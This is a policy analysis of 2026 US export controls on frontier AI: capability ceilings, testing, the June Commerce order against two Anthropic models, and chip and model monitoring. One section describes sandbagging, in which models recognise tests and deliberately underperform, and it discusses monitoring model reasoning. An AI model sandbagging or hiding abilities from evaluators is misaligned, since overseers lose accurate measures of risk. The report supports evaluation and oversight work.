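AISI and CAISI also combine results from many tests into one score for each model, on a scale where a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. A limit set on this scale could remain usable after any single test is out of date. But Kimi K3's combined score came only from ExploitBench, because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so its margin of error was wider than the others'.

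### Testing before training ends

A developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it, and may then find that it can't sell the model abroad. This is a weaker objection to an export rule than to a rule against building dangerous models, because an export rule applies when the model leaves the country, and someone can test it before then.

Developers can also test partly trained versions. On 6 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal uses of the model that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI settled the question on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. If OpenAI had told a regulator on 6 August, the regulator would have had four weeks before the release, far less than the 90 days that US agencies have for disputes over an ordinary licence.

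Testing a model at intervals could miss a late jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in ability with scale as one limitation of its risk assessment. A regulator could require more frequent tests as the model's score nears the ceiling, but the model would still need a final test before export.

### Why a low score proves little

A model that completes an attack in a fair test has the ability, but a model that fails may have been given the wrong tools or stopped too soon. UK AISI says its setup probably understates the abilities of open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to each one. It also could not always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Better software around the model might fix a planning problem without changing the weights.

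The margin is meant to allow for this, and past tests give some idea of how large it should be. If extra computing at run time improved Kimi K3's progress by 59 per cent, as in the earlier British tests, its average on The Last Ones would rise from step 17 to step 27, just short of the leading models. Kimi K3 would then exceed a ceiling at step 25 only if the margin were applied. GLM-5.2, at step 11, would pass even with the margin. But 59 per cent was the maximum gain in tests of other models, and a margin that large would also catch many models that never improve that much.

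A model might also do worse on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. This is more likely if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. A larger computing allowance does not help if a model is holding back, and a margin based on past gains from better tools may be too small.

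Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, and OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning during training and evaluation. The company also wants auditing methods that do not rely on that reasoning alone, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Testers can also train the model further on the test tasks, since a model that has the skill may then show it. Under an export ceiling, the developer loses sales if the model scores too high, which gives it a reason not to test thoroughly, so officials would need to run at least some of the tests themselves.

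### Benchmarks that stop working

In July 2026 the best closed models reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder on about half the tasks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported that Astra had a perfect score by September.

Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, a ceiling defined as a distance behind the frontier stops working, because two models with perfect scores look equal even if one is far better. An absolute ceiling, such as 60 per cent, still works because both models are over it.

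Testers can respond by building harder tests. The British institute's new networks have stronger defences, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of them. New tests make old results harder to compare, so the institute still used 70 of its 96 short tasks to measure GLM-5.2 against earlier models. A law that named a particular test would need an amendment each time officials replaced that test.

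ExploitBench is also public, so its answers can end up in a model's training data and inflate the score. Secret tests avoid this, but in an export system where companies classify their own products before a sale, exporters who can't run the test can't know whether they need a licence. A government could publish practice tasks and run the secret ones itself, but every developer near the ceiling would then have to wait for a government laboratory.

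## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The United States has restricted access to a finished AI model once, without publishing a capability limit or test. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence for both.

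### The letter and the shutdown

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered recipients such as a bank in London, a student in Ohio on a visa and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

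Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

### What is known about the government's motives

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of the letter. The Reuters report, published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, describes the only risk the letter names, a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named a legal category of risk but offered no evidence for it. The Harvard Law Review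 essay similarly notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The events leading up to the order are better established than the government's reasons for it. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report before it acted. Amazon is not an obvious enemy of Anthropic, since it is a large investor in the company and sells it computing. People disagree about how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, called the bypass a narrow failure that exposed a few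 minor, already known software flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all the models it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could check its results. They suggest that the reported example was not dangerous in itself, but someone might still have been able to push the same method further. That possibility is the more charitable explanation of the government's alarm.

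Two other motives have been reported or inferred. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Others suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the export order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that on 27 August a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes retaliation by Commerce easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of it, because it concerned a different department and a different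 action.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, including their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff but did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place but kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

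A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners, some of them foreign, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

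Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passes to an older model. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

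The company also made four commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to its most advanced models, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant safeguard failures and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

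Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the second letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so officials evidently gave that commitment some weight.

Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5. That sequence makes sense if officials were relying on vetted users for Mythos 5 and on better screening for Fable 5. Neither remedy changed what the underlying model could do, so a limit on capability would have restricted both products equally, and as strictly on 1 July as on 12 June.

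### Is use of a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department had never treated access to a hosted model as an export. Whether the law allows it to do so depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are technology in the legal sense, so sharing them with a foreign employee is a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could keep away some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

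The legal case for applying export controls to customers is stronger if the controls cover a model's answers. The export regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of an item they cover. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This argument does not depend on what the user learns about the model.

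Its weakness is that the June letter named two models without listing any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most answers would not help anyone build such an item, so the government would have to defend blocking all of them as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this. The Harvard essay adds that the order covered answers the model had not yet written, whereas BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

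The broadest theory is that any use of the model releases it. Letting a French student in Boston type a question would then count as an export to France under the deemed-export rule. Distillation supports this theory, because enough answers can carry some of the model's ability abroad. But Mayer Brown cite BIS's long-standing view that cloud computing falls outside its rules. The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this authority, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

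The following November, BIS's rule on rented chips still did not treat the rental as an export, which is also hard to reconcile with the June letter.

The letter's two legal grounds have separate problems. The first is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown think the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the section against every foreign person in every country. The second is a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires. They also asked whether he had tested other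 models against the same standard and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which another trade statute protects from control. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question may stay open until the government issues a similar one.

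### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary alternative. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This threshold is the closest thing in US policy to a capability ceiling, although developers can't see it.

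A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come later still, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. The pages revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement reached in the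 lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Publishing the benchmark could spoil it as a test, and a list of what the government worries about would interest an attacker. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the deadlines, how officials choose trusted partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a result.

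### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. About twelve days later, the administration reportedly cleared a broad release.

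*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing without a statute. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and the Anthropic order showed other companies what might happen if they refused. A classified benchmark adds to the pressure because, as the newsletter hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Companies would also not want to miss early access to trusted partners.

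The government's answer is section 3(c) of the order, which says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. OpenAI could in principle have refused, and it described the limited release as a short-term step.

If export-control law allowed the June letter to Anthropic, the executive order did not forbid it. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Judging by the text alone, the Center goes too far in calling the letter a stark contradiction of the order.

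In practice, though, OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch, and it did so two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models offline. From the company's side, that looks much like licensing, but without some of the usual protections, such as a published rule and a timetable for settling disputes. There is no public example yet of a leading developer refusing a request and suffering nothing for it, which would be the strongest evidence against the Center's view.

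### Which failures belong to capability control

Even a well-written capability limit would face some of the problems that arose in June. Safeguards can fail at any time after release, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make them perfect. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers that standard unattainable. A rule that gives credit for safeguards therefore has to specify how bad a failure must be to cancel that credit. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that would score a failure by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it.

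Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things, so by its account the June failure would score low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale, but it would be unwise to let the developer do the scoring.

Any rule that allows Americans but not foreigners to use a hosted model requires the provider to sort users by nationality, which is difficult. With ninety minutes' notice, it was impossible. With a few months' notice, a provider could check identity documents for its most powerful model, but users would lose some privacy, the provider would lose some customers, and some foreign users would still get through on borrowed accounts. A rule limited to military-intelligence users in a few countries would spare nearly all foreigners, but the users it targets are the least likely to give their real names.

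Most of the other failures came from how the government used its power. A published ceiling would have forced officials to explain why models that could reproduce the demonstration stayed on sale. An agreed test before 9 June could have settled the matter before customers depended on Fable 5. The government could also have started with a milder measure, such as a deadline for a fix or a temporary block on security-related requests. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues more generally that the United States has neither a standard way to evaluate these risks nor proportionate remedies for those it finds.

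Controls on chips can be secret too. The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 was private, and "is informed" letters skip public comment whatever they restrict. The lack of an appeal also stems partly from export law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. A challenger like Legion has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than arguing that it made a poor decision.

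R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* rejects the whole idea, arguing that all software has flaws and developers routinely patch them. That is a strong objection to pulling a model over one flaw, but a much weaker one to a capability limit set at, say, the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help, because patching the safeguards leaves that ability in the model.

### Proposals in Congress

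The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its rules, which would settle the question of jurisdiction but little else. BIS would still have to write a control for AI models, because it removed its only entry for model weights in November. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this under existing law by publishing technical parameters in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, so that every developer would know what level of ability concerns the government.

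Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two other proposals that focus on gathering evidence about models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. Mandatory tests would close a gap in the executive order, which lets developers choose not to take part.

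The harder choice is who may block a model, and what they must prove first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay published days before the June letter that the government should be able to stop a deployment if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would limit the government more. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

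The June order would probably have failed that test, at least on the evidence now public. A better-justified order might fail it too, because evaluations can show that a model is able to attack a power grid without showing that anyone is about to use it that way. A government that waits for signs of an imminent attack can still have a hosted model switched off, but it can't recall published weights.

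The Center for American Progress would let the executive act first and face review afterwards. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal. This approach works best for hosted models, because a court can order access restored if the government was wrong. With open weights, the executive would have to act before publication.

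## Monitoring chips and models after they are sold or released

A licence covers one sale, but the buyer can later resell the chip, move it or rent it to someone else. A provider can also lose track of who is using its model. Lifecycle monitoring is meant to detect such changes as they happen.

### Checks on the buyer and visits to the site

Some checks come before delivery. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published these requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever turns a neocloud away. A customer list also goes out of date as soon as the neocloud signs a new customer.

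After delivery, an inspector can visit the data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with the shipping records. Nvidia does this at customer sites. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The inspector learns that the chips were there on one day but, as with supercomputers in the 1990s, may learn little about how they were used.

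The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would accept "periodic" audits as one way to track chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment first, and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is a good one.

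### Location from signal delay

A cheaper check is to ask the chip. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied. The delay limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a message, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Radio links carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

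A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A chip can therefore appear farther from the server than it is, but not closer, unless someone has stolen its key. Indirect cable routes, routers and the time the chip needs to sign its reply also add delay. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to reply even if nobody delays its reply deliberately, and the server could then establish only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres.

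Putting servers close to the chips and using several at once narrows down a chip's location, since the chip must be where the circles around all the servers overlap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It is also hard to show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam, assuming signals travel at fibre speed.

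A good location check establishes that a particular chip was in a particular region when it replied, but not who was using it. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a local bank or a company in Hangzhou is using it. The check also can't explain why a chip has stopped replying, since the chip may be broken, unplugged or in a smuggler's warehouse. A rule based on location checks therefore has to specify how long a chip may go without replying before somebody visits.

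The check also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could answer the check from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News notes a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip seem to be in a permitted place. Ansari thinks delay is harder to fake than GPS, and considers large-scale spoofing a theoretical concern for now.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

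The tool closest to this in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. Bloomberg considered this a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

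The operator installs a small program on each server. It collects readings such as power, temperature and utilisation, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On newer chips it also performs "attestation", in which the chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a built-in certificate. Another Nvidia service then passes or fails the chip by comparing the measurements with the expected values. Attestation runs daily or on demand. The system estimates location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

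Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100, H200 and H20 belong to the older Hopper generation, which the program can monitor but not attest. This gap is awkward because the H200 is the best-known chip that BIS will consider licensing for China.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including chips from makers other than Nvidia, so the tool covers roughly half a per cent of them. Nvidia has announced neither a start date for the requirement nor a penalty for operators that refuse. One possible penalty is to deny them official partner status, which cloud providers can get only if they join a monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

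### What data centres and cloud firms can report

To bill its customers, a cloud company already records the type of chip, the hours, and the network and power used, which is much of what a regulator would want to know. Software can use these records to guess what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in data centres where nobody was trying to fool them. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommendation systems, which gives some customers a reason to disguise what they are doing.

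Power meters are harder to fool but less informative. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A climate simulation could draw the same amount and cause a false alarm, and no published study gives the rate of such errors.

Under customer checks, a provider renting out chips verifies each customer's identity, real owners, key staff and stated purpose, as banks do. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would also have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit. Providers would not need to see the customer's data or code.

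Each provider in this scheme sees only its own customers, so a company can exceed the limit by splitting its rentals. Suppose the limit is about 758 H100s, the equivalent of the remote-access threshold. A company that rents 500 from each of three unconnected providers has almost twice that amount, but each provider sees only about two-thirds of the limit. Providers could pool their records through a regulator if they were willing to share their customer lists with it.

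Outside observers can't fill the gap when so few chips are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. At that ratio, 758 H100s would need less than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even if smaller amounts of computing come to matter, tracking new chips from the factory remains workable because so few factories make them. Finding chips that have already disappeared does not remain workable. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner but had located the facilities for only 15 per cent, in a search limited to large sites.

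The case for recording chips when they are made and sold is strong, but a registry started today would miss the millions already in use unless their owners declared them.

### Which hardware mechanisms exist

Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. The most advanced have working systems or functional prototypes, and the next need engineering but no new basic research. Those on the third step still need research and development, and those on the lowest are ideas with no clear way to build them.

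| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and account suspension | Deployable | In everyday use |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Long used in other fields |
| Location from signal delay, in software | Near-term | Suitable security hardware already on the H100 |
| Registry of individual chips | Near-term | Needs unique identifiers and shared records |
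| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Requires research | Ordinary counters exist, secure ones don't |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Requires research | Early research protocols |
| Off-switches tied to a licence | Requires research | Detailed designs |
| Limits on links between chips, set in the chip | Speculative | No such chip exists |
| Joint approval of training by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

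Counting operations on the chip would show how much computing the owner has done, which location checks can't. The H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for debugging, and someone with access to the firmware could reach them. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would instead scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it guards until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. In another scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

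The designs are further along than the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that the new chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A government that started now might have a useful system between 2032 and 2034, which is a long wait given the current rate of progress in AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about the wait. They argue that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would already be enough inside a monitored data centre, because in the worst case someone can cut the power to the building. But they are writing about an international agreement whose members let inspectors in, and they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A country that only exports the chips has no such access unless the buyer agrees.

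### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some chip monitoring compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but it would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip.

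The Commerce Department would choose among them. Audits would look much like the visits that Nvidia already makes, while location signals would put most of the burden on the chip designer. The committee text limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, which would probably exclude on-chip counting and licence-based off-switches.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act needed to attach it to a larger bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*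 (Faisal, 2026) describes the act at that stage as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring.

A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A former White House official they cite said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

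### Easier terms for chips with security features

Conditional export controls encourage chipmakers to add security features without requiring them to. A chip with approved features gets a licence exemption or a faster decision, while the same chip without them goes through the normal licence process. Nvidia or AMD can then decide whether the extra sales are worth the engineering work.

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, known as the low-volume licence exception, allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year. This was convenient for universities and smugglers alike. Someone who set up ten shell companies could order 17,000 chips in small lots, with no official reviewing the orders beforehand. A proposed change would have reserved the exception for chips with security features. If the feature was location verification, a university would still get its chips quickly, while a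 smuggler's chips would either report a location in the wrong country or stop reporting.

BIS ended the exception when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule, but officials could attach the same condition to another exception. They would have to decide which part of the licence review the feature replaces. A location check can reasonably replace some of the review of resale to China, but not the check on who will rent the chips, so an exception based on location alone would still allow remote access.

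BIS has also sought comment on conditions that concern what a chip can do. Ansari describes one resulting proposal, which would limit a chip's links to chips outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A buyer could run models on the group but would struggle to combine many groups for a large training run. This approach is becoming less effective as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

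### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip firms, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence became public. That decision makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia's newest chips. The objection is stronger for older chips and smaller manufacturers.

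The cost of monitoring depends heavily on the method. Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free, and a network of location servers costs little compared with a data centre. Inspections cost more because each needs trained people, and customer checks take time at every cloud firm, including those with no suspicious customers.

Privacy is a more serious complaint. Readings of power and utilisation could show a competitor when a laboratory is training a large model, and Nvidia has not stated whether BIS will see the data outside audits. Nvidia replies that the program can't change anything on the server, collects only machine data, and has public source code that customers can check. A regulator could protect privacy further by asking for less data, since verifying a chip's location requires a signed reply and a time but not the chip's temperature.

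Security features can also have flaws. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, was supposed to keep secrets even from the machine's owner, but researchers broke it repeatedly. A flaw in a location check might let some smuggled chips go unnoticed, but one in an off-switch could be much worse, since whoever stole the signing key might be able to shut down data centres across the world. It therefore makes sense to keep location checks separate from any power to disable the chip.

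Foreign buyers have reason to care about that separation. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and pointed to American plans for chip tracking. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that Nvidia insists the service has no "kill switch". Buyers can examine the published program, but not everything inside the chip. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shut-off political, because a shut-off switch would give one government power over everybody else's computing. Several governments could share control of the switch, but nobody has designed a detailed way to do this.

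### Monitoring a model

Developers have to protect the weights first, because account checks are of little use once somebody else has a copy. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, about a hundred million times as much as a long chat reply. If a developer caps the data leaving its servers at 10 megabits per second, an intruder needs about six days to send out a model of that size, which gives the security staff time to notice. The cap has to cover all the servers together, or the intruder can divide the file among them. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

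Running a model in someone else's data centre is riskier. Some chips have a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This could let a developer send encrypted weights abroad and decrypt them only inside the chip. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that it did not yet protect jobs running across several chips, which is how large models usually run.

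Account checks help establish who is using a model, but they can miss distillation that is spread across many accounts. In the distillation that Anthropic blamed on three Chinese companies, its figures show that the fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A provider that looked at one account at a time might notice nothing, so it has to look for accounts that share payment details, send similar questions or become active at the same time.

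Usage monitoring covers what people ask, and its main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, it will flag 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Banning every flagged user would be unjustifiable, so it is more sensible to use a milder response, such as Anthropic's practice of passing flagged coding requests to an older model. Monitoring also requires the provider to read or store private conversations, even if only by machine.

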